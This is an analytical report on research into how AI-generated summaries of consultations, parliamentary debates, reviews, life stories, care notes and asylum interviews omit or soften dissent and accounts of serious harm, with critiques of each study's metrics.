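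Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. It made GPT-5's summaries worse, lowering the implied score for a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28. Summarising in stages helped more. The models summarised each speech separately, combined the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in four separate summaries, and then wrote the final version. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the middle speaker's score from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38.

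Speakers' language and party also affected how well the summaries represented them, though language had less effect than speaking order. The Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, even when working from the Parliament's official English translations, perhaps because the translations had already lost some of the content. The Claude models also included more of what left-of-centre parties argued, as did Phi-4 once the step-by-step method stopped it from ignoring so many speakers.

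Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the party gap is mostly due to omission, and that the summaries didn't misrepresent the disadvantaged parties more often. This is hard to be sure of because of how they scored accuracy. A speaker missing from the summary got a perfect score, because the summary attributed nothing false to them. A party whose members were often left out would therefore tend to look accurately represented.

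These patterns don't concern dissent directly, since a supporter who speaks in the middle of a debate is as likely to disappear as an opponent, but they show that a summary can omit an objection for reasons unrelated to its merits. The difference from Zhu and colleagues' result on order may come from the material. The comments in that study were short and anonymous, so a summary that missed one comment about tariffs probably included a similar one from elsewhere in the list. A similar speech can't replace a missing one in a parliamentary debate, because each has to appear under its speaker's name, and no other letter can replace a bereaved brother's.

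### Eight good reviews and two bad ones

A summary can also underrepresent one side of an argument without omitting it. Li and colleagues measure this with two entailment-based scores, Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity.

Suppose a hotel has ten reviews, eight positive and two negative. All eight positive reviews praise the staff, and four also praise the breakfast. One negative review complains of a slow lift, and the other reports that a faulty heater put the writer's daughter in hospital. Four summaries each begin with "Guests praised the staff" and add one more sentence.

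| Second sentence | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews | Equal Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some liked the breakfast." | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| "One found the lift slow." | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| "A faulty heater put one guest's daughter in hospital." | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| "There were also problems." | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Coverage is the chance that a randomly chosen review from the group supports a randomly chosen sentence of the summary. In the breakfast summary, eight positive reviews support one sentence and four support the other. That is 12 of 16 possible matches, or 0.75. The Equal Coverage score measures how far each group's coverage is from the coverage of all the reviews together:

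EC = (1/K) × Σ |overall coverage − coverage of group k|

K is the number of groups, and a lower score is fairer. Overall coverage for the breakfast summary is 12/20, or 0.6, so the score is the average of 0.15 and 0.6, or 0.375.

Li and colleagues designed Equal Coverage to replace proportional representation, under which the mix of sentences in a summary should match the mix of source texts. Eight of the ten reviews are positive, so under this rule 80 per cent of the summary should be too. The breakfast summary is 100 per cent positive and the lift summary 50 per cent, so the breakfast summary comes closer, even though it omits both complaints. Equal Coverage avoids this problem because it allows one sentence to cover eight people who agree.

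But it gives the lift and the heater the same score, because it counts matching reviews and doesn't measure what happened to the reviewers. The sentence "There were also problems" gets a perfect score, because vague wording raises coverage, as it did with the clinic letters.

Coverage Parity is useful for detecting whether a system consistently favours one side across a whole collection of summaries. In the lift summary, coverage of the negative reviews is 0.20 below the overall figure. If another hotel's summary put the negative reviews 0.20 above it, the two would cancel out and the system would get a perfect score. That score wouldn't show whether the first summary had left out the guest whose daughter went to hospital.

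People judged 25 summaries on which Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed, and they sided with Equal Coverage on 17. But they had first listed every distinct opinion in the reviews, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of coverage. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), which trains models for fairer coverage, makes this standard explicit by having judges compare the share of distinct positive opinions that a summary mentions with the share of distinct negative ones. This standard also gives a complaint about a slow lift the same weight as one about a dangerous heater.

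Li and colleagues tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news. For Amazon reviews, they chose equal numbers of mostly positive, mostly neutral and mostly negative sets. When they analysed each type of set separately, most models favoured whichever side was larger, although all 13 covered negative reviews more than positive ones overall.

In mostly negative sets, all six models in this comparison gave positive reviews less coverage than average, by 0.034 to 0.077. In mostly positive sets, five of the six gave negative reviews less coverage, by 0.005 to 0.049, while GPT-3.5 gave them slightly more. So outnumbered critics did lose coverage, but generally less than outnumbered admirers did. These models are now old, and each set contained only eight reviews, so the result may not hold for a current model summarizing thousands of consultation responses. Aghaebe and colleagues designed their method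 of merging critics' verdicts to prevent this kind of loss.

### How much space should one grave complaint get?

If a thirty-word summary gave each of the ten clinic letters equal space, the tenth would get three words, barely enough to mention that somebody died.

There is still a good argument for proportional space. A reader who sees two paragraphs for a plan and two against will probably assume that opinion is evenly divided. If 95 per cent of people support the plan, equal space can make a handful of people with an eccentric objection look like half the public. But proportional space rewards whoever can organise the most letters, and it gives readers mostly repetition.

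Equal space also depends on how someone defines the groups. If the groups are supporters and opponents of the closure, the three opponents share half the summary, and a writer could use all of that half to discuss longer journeys. If each distinct objection is its own group, the death gets as much space as the journeys, but so would a trivial complaint, such as one about the colour of the new clinic's door.

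Voting theory offers a compromise called justified representation. If n people take part and a summary has room for k points, any group of at least n/k people who agree on a point must include someone who supports at least one point in the summary. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied this rule to ranking comments about campus protests. The rule significantly improved representation without harming other measures of conversation quality.

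*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that the guarantee is limited. If seven opinions are selected, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy the rule, leaving the other five unconstrained. The paper considers a stricter version in which every selected opinion represents about the same number of people, but that leaves even less room for a view that only one person holds.

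Neither version would protect the tenth letter, because a rule based on numbers can protect a sizeable minority but not a single witness. With ten letters and room for five points, a group needs two members to be guaranteed a place, so the two people who object to longer journeys qualify but the bereaved brother doesn't. With ten thousand responses and room for twenty points, a group would need 500 members.

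Allocating space by seriousness would protect him, and the idea has a legal precedent. As *DOCKET* notes, US agencies must answer significant comments on their proposed rules, and significance doesn't depend on how many people made the point. The study also found that different groups tend to raise different concerns. Industry, for example, mainly writes about costs, while labour unions write about safety. If space depended on numbers, the attention safety received could depend on how many unions wrote in.

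The main objection to this approach is that somebody has to decide what is serious, and writers who know this may exaggerate. A published scale like the one for hospital complaints would make these decisions more consistent and easier to challenge. Exaggeration is harder to prevent, but officials can't investigate a false report of a death unless they hear about it.

A summary also doesn't have to choose as sharply between numbers and seriousness as it might seem, because reporting numbers takes little space. "Seven of the ten respondents supported the closure" is eight words, and it would be no longer for 7,000 of 10,000. Once the summary has given the count, it doesn't have to divide its space according to the size of each side, and most of the remaining words can go to the most serious objections.

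## What happened to critics in government consultations?

Canada's government used language models to summarise a 2025 consultation on AI policy, then published both the summary and the responses, which allowed an outside researcher to audit how critics were represented. The audit found that two sections of the summary had little in common with several hundred responses, many of them critical. But it measured whether texts covered similar subjects, not how strongly they were worded, and its most striking claim, that the summaries did worse than randomly chosen responses, was not kept in the revised version.

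### How Canada summarised 64,600 answers

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry responsible for the country's AI strategy, asked the public 26 questions about what the next version should contain. It was the largest consultation in the ministry's history, with over 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 participants. About 83 per cent of the participants wrote as individuals.

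ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how the ministry processed the answers to its consultation. A survey program picked out keywords, topics and sentiment. ISED also built its own system, in which four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages to make sure at least 90 per cent of answers went into the right category. Outside researchers suggested a way to improve the search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED then drafted its report from the output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly.

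Even at a 90 per cent success rate, about 6,500 answers could be in the wrong category. The rate also measures only whether answers were sorted correctly. A reviewer can confirm that "AI will ruin my daughter's education" belongs under education without looking at how the final report describes it.

The report includes few numbers. In *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit points out that respondents supposedly "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but it isn't clear who did or how many. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit later analysed keywords in the responses and found that people were as concerned about the harms of AI as excited about its economic benefits.

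ISED acknowledged the critics. It wrote that people were divided between optimism and scepticism and, in the section on investment, that "skepticism runs deep". The section on education gives a different impression, opening with the statement that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both general digital literacy and advanced AI expertise.

The ministry used the same method on 32 reports from its expert task force, and the resulting summary consists almost entirely of shared themes. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, uploaded the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the areas of disagreement as well as the main themes. An official who reads only the shared themes cannot tell whether the experts agreed on everything or the summary left out their disputes.

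### How the audit measured coverage

Mahajan audited two sections of six sentences each, one on education and skills and the other on safe AI and public trust. After removing very short, duplicate, off-topic and French responses, Mahajan had 2,496 on education and 2,757 on trust. The first version of the audit, from April 2026, counts these as 5,253 respondents, but most people answered on both topics. The revised version correctly counts 2,861 participants.

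A response's coverage is its highest cosine similarity to any of the six sentences:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of response i and sⱼ is the embedding of sentence j. Suppose a response has similarities of 0.21, 0.35, 0.28, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.33 to the six sentences. Its coverage is the highest of these, 0.35.

The first version classified a response as "excluded" if its coverage was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread) below the average for its topic. The cut-off was 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust, so the response in the example would count as excluded. "Low coverage" is a more accurate name, because a response can fall below the cut-off even if a sentence in the summary refers to it.

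Mahajan also grouped responses with similar embeddings into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. The language model GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on the ten responses closest to its centre. The table shows some of the clusters from the first version.

| Cluster | Topic | Responses | Low coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1 |
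| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 173 | 78.6 |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3 |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5 |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0 |

Several other supportive clusters had rates close to zero.

Anyone can check the educational technology result without embeddings. According to Mahajan, people in this cluster objected to data exploitation, corporate control of the technology and the loss of traditional teaching. ISED's six sentences on education mention none of these objections. They list job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency" instead. This looks like a real omission, at least from the section where a reader would expect to find them.

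### Did they score badly because they were critics?

The first version reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9 per cent of participants on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. These totals mean very little, because the cut-off was one standard deviation below the average, and about 16 per cent of values in any bell-shaped distribution fall below that point.

If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average and the cut-off would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would count as excluded. The share excluded also depends on where the cut-off is set. On education, it is 31.8 per cent with a cut-off half a standard deviation below the average and 1.6 per cent with a cut-off two standard deviations below. On trust, the shares are 26.4 and 4.6 per cent.

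The differences between clusters are more informative, because the formula does not force the low scores to come from the same few groups. The order of the clusters also stayed the same wherever Mahajan set the cut-off. Two other embedding models classified 86 to 91 per cent of responses the same way as the first, but about 73 per cent would match by chance, because only one response in six is below the cut-off.

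But critics were not always covered worse than supporters. One sceptical cluster had a low-coverage rate of 0.7 per cent, while a cluster that favoured regulation had a rate of 50.2 per cent. The cluster on holistic education and community engagement, which doesn't sound especially hostile to AI, accounts for about 105 of the 421 low scores on education. The cluster names are also rough guides, because each is based on ten responses, which may not represent a cluster of several hundred. Mahajan's scores for how well the typical words in each cluster belong together were also poor for both topics.

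A simpler explanation for most of the pattern is that people scored badly if they didn't address what ISED had asked. The education questions asked which skills a digital economy requires and how to improve AI literacy. Someone who answered that schools should keep AI out of the classroom had rejected the premise, and a summary organised around the questions had no obvious place for that answer. An AI sceptic who wrote about transparency, bias or privacy used much the same vocabulary as the summary and could score well.

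A summary that follows the questionnaire will tend to leave out people who object to a plan altogether, because they are more likely than the plan's supporters to reject the premise of a question about how to carry it out. This would be a serious problem even if nobody intended it. The remedy might be to change the questions or add a section for people who reject them, and using a different language model might make no difference.

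The audit also found that people with low coverage on one topic were more likely to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 participants who answered on both topics, 154 had low coverage on both, compared with about 54 expected if the two were unrelated. Length may be part of the reason. The shortest fifth of responses scored almost 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, which is about a third of a standard deviation on education. A person who writes one blunt sentence on every subject will tend to score badly on all of them. Responses that were unusual within their cluster also scored lower, as did outliers in DeliberationBank, the collection of opinions from Zhu and colleagues.

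### Did the summaries do worse than random responses?

In the first version, the official summaries scored lower on coverage than Mahajan's baseline of six randomly drawn responses. They averaged 0.514 on education and 0.533 on trust, which Mahajan reported as 9.1 and 8.0 per cent worse than the baseline.

This comparison favored the random responses. Each one contained a participant's answers to as many as three questions, so six of them could cover far more than six sentences could. They were also written in the same style as the texts they were matched against, and embeddings partly reflect style.

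The statistical evidence was also weaker than it seemed. On both topics, the official score was about 2.1 standard deviations below the average of the random draws. If those draws followed a bell curve, about 2 per cent would score that low or lower, but the paper reports odds of less than one in a thousand.

In the revised abstract, Mahajan compares the official summaries with random text of the same length and gets the opposite result. The official summaries had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The audit therefore no longer supports the claim that Canada's summaries were worse than random. Scores for random responses are a reliable floor for judging other summaries only if the texts are equally long.

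The revised abstract still reports that low coverage was concentrated in particular clusters, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight. Few or no responses fell below the threshold in several of the better-covered clusters. The abstract gives no percentages for individual clusters, so the rates of 78.6 and 88.1 per cent come only from the first version, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

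The revision adds a more useful comparison, between the official summary and extracts of the same length that Mahajan selected from some of the responses. When tested on other responses, the extracts had better coverage both on average and among the worst-covered responses. Mahajan chose the extracts to raise coverage, so this isn't surprising, and an official may find a list of quotations harder to use than six connected sentences. Still, the result suggests that a summary of the same length could have better covered the people the official summary neglected, so lack of space isn't a complete excuse.

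### Did the summaries weaken the criticism?

Coverage can't show whether a summary preserves the severity of dissent, because it mostly reflects what a text is about. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". Mahajan considers this a legitimate generalisation that a similarity score might wrongly register as exclusion, and so treats low coverage as a reason to investigate rather than proof that someone was left out.

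However, the example is also a clear case of attenuation. The writer predicted the end of a profession, and the summary mentions a worry about jobs. The audit would count such a response as covered if it scored above the cut-off and as excluded if it scored below, but neither label would show that the summary had weakened it.

Other parts of the first version come closer to measuring force. Mahajan extracted key phrases from the responses and the summaries, matched them, and used GPT-4o-mini to assess whether each of 40 matched concepts had kept its strength. The model classified 30 as preserved, nine as softened and one as more abstract. The softening mostly affected language about urgency, opposition and risk.

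The same model compared each sentence on education with the ten responses nearest to it. It rated four of the six sentences as more neutral or abstract than the responses, one as matching them and one as reversing their position. The sentence rated as a reversal seems more like a weaker version of the same view than its opposite. ISED wrote that respondents emphasised critical thinking and ethical reasoning "over narrow technical training", while the nearest responses called for the humanities to replace training focused on AI. The equivalent results for trust were too inconsistent for Mahajan to use.

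These findings suggest that some attenuation took place, but they are tentative. They cover only a few dozen phrases and six sentences. The measure of reliability was how often GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer across five runs, which would not reveal an error it made every time, such as accepting "concerns about" as a fair paraphrase of "will destroy".

In the official text's section on trust, ISED wrote that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation and penalties, which preserves a good deal of the intensity of their dissent. But the section does not mention people who wanted no AI at all, although Mahajan placed 321 of the 2,757 responses in a cluster named "Rejection of AI and its implications". Readers are likely to conclude that even the harshest critics were asking for rules.

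The last sentence on education is closer to neutral reframing. It lists three concerns, including environmental harm, and then describes them as "reinforcing the need for human-centred education", which turns an objection to AI into an argument for a particular kind of course.

Mahajan also found that responses with an assertive style scored about 0.02 higher than comparable ones without it. This is weak evidence that forceful writing helps, because Mahajan identified the style by words such as "must", "requires" and "essential", which are common in policy documents and have little to do with anger or harm. A lobbyist's submission would probably count as more assertive than the letter about the ambulance. Mahajan claims in the paper's discussion that people who use direct language are covered less well, which contradicts these results.

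The audit cannot establish whether language models caused any of this, because ISED's staff checked and edited the output and nobody wrote a summary of the same responses without AI. Mahajan describes the gaps as a structural property of summarising with neural networks, but a civil servant working through the same 26 questions might have written much the same six sentences.

### The same comment from two different people

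In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment in the United States to test whether summaries depend on who seems to have written a comment. They took 182 real comments on two proposed changes to environmental rules and removed anything that identified the commenters. They then added an invented name and occupation to the beginning of each comment and repeated the name at the end. The 16 names suggested different races and genders, and the occupation was either financial analyst or street vendor.

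Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised every version, given only the instruction "Summarize this public comment". With some further tests, this produced over 106,000 summaries. The comment was the same each time, so any consistent difference between the two occupations had to come from the label. The table shows how the summaries changed when the author was described as a street vendor instead of a financial analyst.

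| Measure | Change for street vendor |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the comment | −0.010 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to +1 | +0.028 |
| Summary length as a share of the comment's length | −0.003 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | −0.71 |

The summaries for street vendors were slightly less similar to the comments and slightly more positive, and they used simpler language. Similarity fell for all eight models, most for Anthropic's and least for Google's. Names associated with different races had no consistent effect, and gender had no effect.

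These differences are small. Occupation accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in similarity, and with so many summaries, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The summaries also sometimes name the occupation, as in "Mary Miller, a street vendor", which may move a summary's embedding away from that of a comment about power plants. Part of the effect could therefore come from the occupation's name rather than from how the model treated the argument.

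The reading level is especially vulnerable to this problem. Kim and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". In a 100-word summary that mentions the occupation once, the shorter term alone lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/100, or 0.35, which is half of the reported effect. In a 50-word summary, it would account for the whole effect. Removing names and occupations from the summaries before scoring them would show how much of the effect remains.

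The shift in tone matters most for dissent, because a more positive summary of an objection could be a milder one, but it is also the least reliable result. When the researchers repeated the test on 25 comments with other prompts, the shift persisted with a prompt for brevity and disappeared with a prompt for a more systematic summary. Tone scores also varied more than the other measures across repeat runs on the same comments.

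The average is also hard to interpret. The sentiment classifier scores most texts close to −1 or +1, so a change of 0.028 could mean that about one summary in 70 flipped from very negative to very positive while the rest stayed the same. The comments also included support for the proposals, so a more positive tone doesn't necessarily mean that an objection became weaker.

Kim and colleagues report that in extreme cases models seemed to dismiss substantive content from a street vendor. Their main example is a Gemini 2.5 Flash summary stating that "no further substantive feedback was provided". The appendix shows that the "comment" was a notice somebody had pasted in from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. When no name was attached, the same model described it as an announcement from the Environmental Protection Agency. The first summary left out the notice's contents,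 but it didn't dismiss anybody's argument. In a more typical case, the summaries differed only in minor wording.

How well people wrote affected the summaries more than their supposed occupation did. Kim and colleagues had models rate each comment from 1 to 5 for content, organisation, language, vocabulary and mechanics, and people settled the larger disagreements. A comment that scored one point higher on average had a summary that was 0.094 more similar to it, about nine times the effect of occupation. Part of this effect may be appropriate, because a clear argument is easier to summarise than a confused one.

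When the researchers added spelling and grammatical errors to weaker comments, however, the summaries hardly changed. Typing errors in a bereaved person's hurried letter would probably matter little, but the writer might be at a disadvantage if the letter is disorganised or never states its main point. Some evidence also suggested that the gap between the two occupations was wider for poorly written comments, although the researchers treat this as a possibility to test rather than a finding.

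### What did the trials against human analysts compare?

The British government's tool, Consult, was first used on a live consultation by the Scottish Government, which had received more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult identified themes in the responses, officials refined them, and the tool then assigned each response to the themes that fitted it. Officials also went through the responses by hand for comparison. The technology department, DSIT, reported that the tool agreed with the officials most of the time, and that the disagreements made a negligible difference to the ranking of the themes.

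That is good evidence that Consult can count how often people raise a subject, but not evidence about how seriously they raise it. Suppose one person writes that a laser treatment left her with permanent burns, and another writes that clinics should display their certificates more prominently. If Consult and an official both put these responses under "safety", they would agree perfectly. Each response would add one to the total for safety, so the ranking would be right, but whatever the minister reads could still leave out the burns.

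A comparison of this kind also uses the human analysts' work as the standard. If officials routinely file a death under "access to services", a tool that does the same will get a perfect score. Contractors who sorted photocopied comments into piles may have lost as much of the severity as a language model does, and a study that measures only agreement would not show it.

The New Zealand trial involved the ministries responsible for business, education and primary industries. Victoria University of Wellington's description of it doesn't mention any test of whether the summaries preserved the strength of objections.

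Imbue, an AI company, summarised individuals' submissions to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. Imbue concentrated on individuals because their letters were less formal and structured than those from organisations, and offered views that would otherwise be hard to gather on a large scale. Their letters are therefore a good test of whether summaries preserve anger and personal experience. But Imbue's stated goal was to summarise the submissions "accurately and concisely", and a summary could meet that goal even if it described an accusation as a concern.

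The published accounts of these three projects don't show that anyone checked whether the summaries preserved the strength of objections. In the Scottish case, this check would have taken little extra work, since officials were already going through the responses. They could have marked the most serious harm reported under each theme, then checked whether it appeared in the final summary.

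## What happens to accounts of harm in testimony, case records and grievances?

Consultation responses often predict harm, while testimony and complaints usually describe harm that has already happened. In studies of life stories and care notes, language models sometimes left such events out of their summaries or referred to them only as a "situation" or a health need. Britain's Home Office has checked some AI summaries of asylum interviews, but its rules allow a summary to pass even if it omits the most important facts.

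### A life story in seven sentences

Subbiah and colleagues analysed 154 accounts from interviews in which American adults imagined their life as a book and described its main chapters. The accounts averaged about 3,500 words and covered falling in love and finding joy, but also addiction, racial violence and sexual violence. Three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) each summarised every account five times. The researchers couldn't test large commercial models because their privacy agreement allowed only open models on secure hardware.

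The psychology researchers' comments on eight of the interviews provide the most relevant evidence, with examples of grave events that the summaries omitted or glossed over. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. One woman talked in depth about being sexually abused as a child, and the models didn't mention it. A summary of another interview reported a father's murder, but in a matter-of-fact way. That summary lost emotional tone more than severity, since it still told the reader about the murder.

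The objection was still common after Subbiah and colleagues removed the comments that arose because readers misunderstood how much of the interview the summaries covered. But they don't report how many grave events the accounts contained or what share the models omitted, so nobody can calculate an omission rate from the study.

The prompt may explain some of the omissions. It asked for five to seven sentences on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?", followed by a list of the person's core values. A careful answer to that question might well leave out a brother's death. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models avoid mentioning the sexual abuse, but they didn't test this, and it wouldn't obviously explain why the brother's death was left out.

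The paper prints a person's summary of one woman's life beside a summary by Llama-3.1-8B. The human summary described her parents' struggle for money, both her brothers' severe health problems, and training for her first job that overwhelmed her so much that she didn't take it. The model's summary described a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and a successful career as a secretary, and its list of themes included gratitude, resilience and contentment. The human summary is much longer, so it had more room for hardships, but the model's summary was long enough to include the woman's interest in ballroom dancing.

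### Whose stories changed most?

The models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as values. Some of this presumably reflects what people said, because many of them had overcome something. To separate the models' contribution from the speakers', the researchers kept each interview the same but added a sentence to the prompt giving the speaker's race and gender, then compared the new lists of values with the old ones. The experiment with invented street vendors and financial analysts also kept the comments the same.

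When the prompt described the speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth. Llama-3.1-8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Even without these labels, the summaries made white men's stories more positive in tone than other people's and used more words associated with competence for them. For Black men, the summaries shifted more towards words associated with warmth. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences are small. They also tested so many categories that some differences probably arose by chance.

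The psychology researchers rated the summaries' accuracy from 1 to 4. The table gives their average ratings by the speaker's race and, separately, by gender.

| Model | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

All three models summarised women's stories more accurately than men's, while the gap between Black and white speakers depended on the model. The readers found racial stereotypes in about a fifth of the summaries that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen wrote about Black speakers, and in none of those they wrote about white speakers. There were only eight speakers, so one or two badly handled interviews could produce most of these differences.

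Some summaries made the speaker look worse rather than making the events look milder. A Black participant described growing up in Black communities with little positive contact with white people, and a model described this as "hatred for white people". Another had done well at school before family problems contributed to his addiction, but a model wrote that his entire life had revolved around addiction. A reader of either summary would blame the speaker for something the speaker had attributed at least partly to circumstances.

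### One set of care notes, two genders

A much larger experiment shows that a model can describe the same need as more or less serious. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took records from a London local authority in which social workers had described older people's care needs, and used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman then discarded pairs that no longer matched sentence by sentence, which left 617.

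Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were BART and T5, from 2019, and two were small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table gives word counts from Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

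| Gemma's wording | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Men's summaries contained about 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms than women's. The typical difference was small, at roughly one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries. The word "text" appears so often in women's summaries because Gemma tended to open them by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), while it began men's summaries with the man. Gemma also often described women as managing well "despite" their impairments.

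Differences in sentiment were also small. In summaries about women, one classifier labelled about four more sentences in every hundred positive, and another gave scores 0.007 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between the two classifiers was only 0.09, which is a good reason to rely on the word counts instead.

The gap in Gemma's summaries comes mainly from leaving out women's health problems, rather than from inventing illnesses for men. To check, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had added a term that wasn't in the record.

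Rickman argues that this could affect who gets help, because care managers use such records to decide how urgently someone needs it. That is plausible, especially where a man is described as having a "complex medical history" and an otherwise identical woman only as living in a town house. But no care workers took part in the experiment, and an in-person assessment should correct some false impressions.

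The experiment compares summaries about men with summaries about women rather than with their sources, so it can't show how much severity was lost for either group. A model that called every broken bone a "health issue" for both genders would appear fair. Llama 3, which treated men and women equally, used about 13,700 physical health terms for women and 13,600 for men. Both counts are lower than Gemma's even for women, although the summaries may have differed in length. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because swapping the gender could change their meaning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models summarise harm that one person has done to another.

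### Who did what to whom?

Neutral reframing is easy to see in Rickman's paired summaries, because the man's version shows what the model could have kept in the woman's. In one pair, Gemma wrote that Mr Smith needed reassessment after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck". The woman's version reads, "The text describes Mrs. Smith's current situation and her healthcare needs." Both statements are accurate, but only the first mentions an injury. In another pair, the man's summary lists "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's refers to "subsequent health complications" on a "healthcare journey".

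These summaries do not show that anyone was to blame for the fall or the infection. A third pair, in which carers had been arriving late when the main carer was on leave, is more useful for understanding complaints because somebody was at fault.

| | Mr Smith's summary | Mrs Smith's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the problem? | Carers | Carers |
| What did they do? | Arrived late | Arrived late |
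| Whom did it affect? | Mr Smith | Nobody mentioned |
| How? | Disrupted a routine that matters to him | Not mentioned |
| What happened next? | Not mentioned | The agency received reports, and the problems are "usually resolved promptly" |

Mrs Smith's summary mentions the people responsible but not the person they let down, which shows that a small change in wording can remove the victim from a complaint. It also presents her problem as an administrative one that somebody else is already dealing with. Rickman doesn't print the original record for this pair, and the search for invented content covered only medical terms, so that reassurance could have come from either the social worker or the model. Gemma's output also varies from run to run, so one pair can't show that gender caused the difference.

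Losing the person responsible is just as easy. Suppose an employee writes, "My supervisor grabbed my arm in the stockroom and said he'd cut my shifts if I told anyone." Here are three ways to summarise this invented grievance:

Suppose a worker reports in a grievance that she was grabbed by the arm and threatened with fewer shifts. A summary could reduce this to "She had an altercation with her supervisor," which omits the grab and the threat, or to "She raised concerns about conduct in the stockroom," which also omits the supervisor.

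The first summary keeps the harm and the victim, but its passive verb leaves out the supervisor. The second mentions both people, but "altercation" suggests they fought each other. Words such as "conflict", "dispute" and "breakdown in the relationship" have the same effect. The third leaves out the supervisor and describes the employee only as raising concerns. A search for negative words might give the second summary a worse score than the third, but an employer would not learn from either that the supervisor used force against the employee and then threatened her.

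A summary can also mention both people but leave out the act, as in "She complained about her supervisor's behaviour." An investigator can at least learn from it whom to interview. It is more useful than the first summary for assigning the investigation, because it identifies the supervisor, but less useful for assessing the danger, because it omits the force.

### Asylum interviews

An asylum decision depends partly on who harmed the claimant, why, how serious the harm was and whether the authorities at home would offer protection. Suppose a woman says that soldiers held her head under water while asking where her husband was. The summary "The claimant had problems with the military because of her husband" identifies the soldiers and hints at a motive, but a caseworker would not learn from it that she had been tortured.

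The Home Office has given all its asylum caseworkers a tool that summarises interview transcripts, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, but its account relies largely on ministers' answers and official disclosures. The group reports that the full rollout began in April 2026 and that the tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then about two years old.

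The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilot that came first. Caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups.

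However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or missing information. The comparison of decisions therefore covers only summaries that a person had already approved, and doesn't measure the effect of the bad ones. The Home Office doesn't separate inaccuracies from omissions in the 9 per cent, or describe what was missing.

Only 26 caseworkers answered the evaluation's survey about the remaining summaries. Of these, 77 per cent thought the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought they contained the right amount of information. Twenty-three per cent, or about six people, were not fully confident in them. The summaries had no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a phrase had to search for the original passage.

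### What counts as a failed summary?

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed, which leaves 19 in neither group. Failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had gone through it failed.

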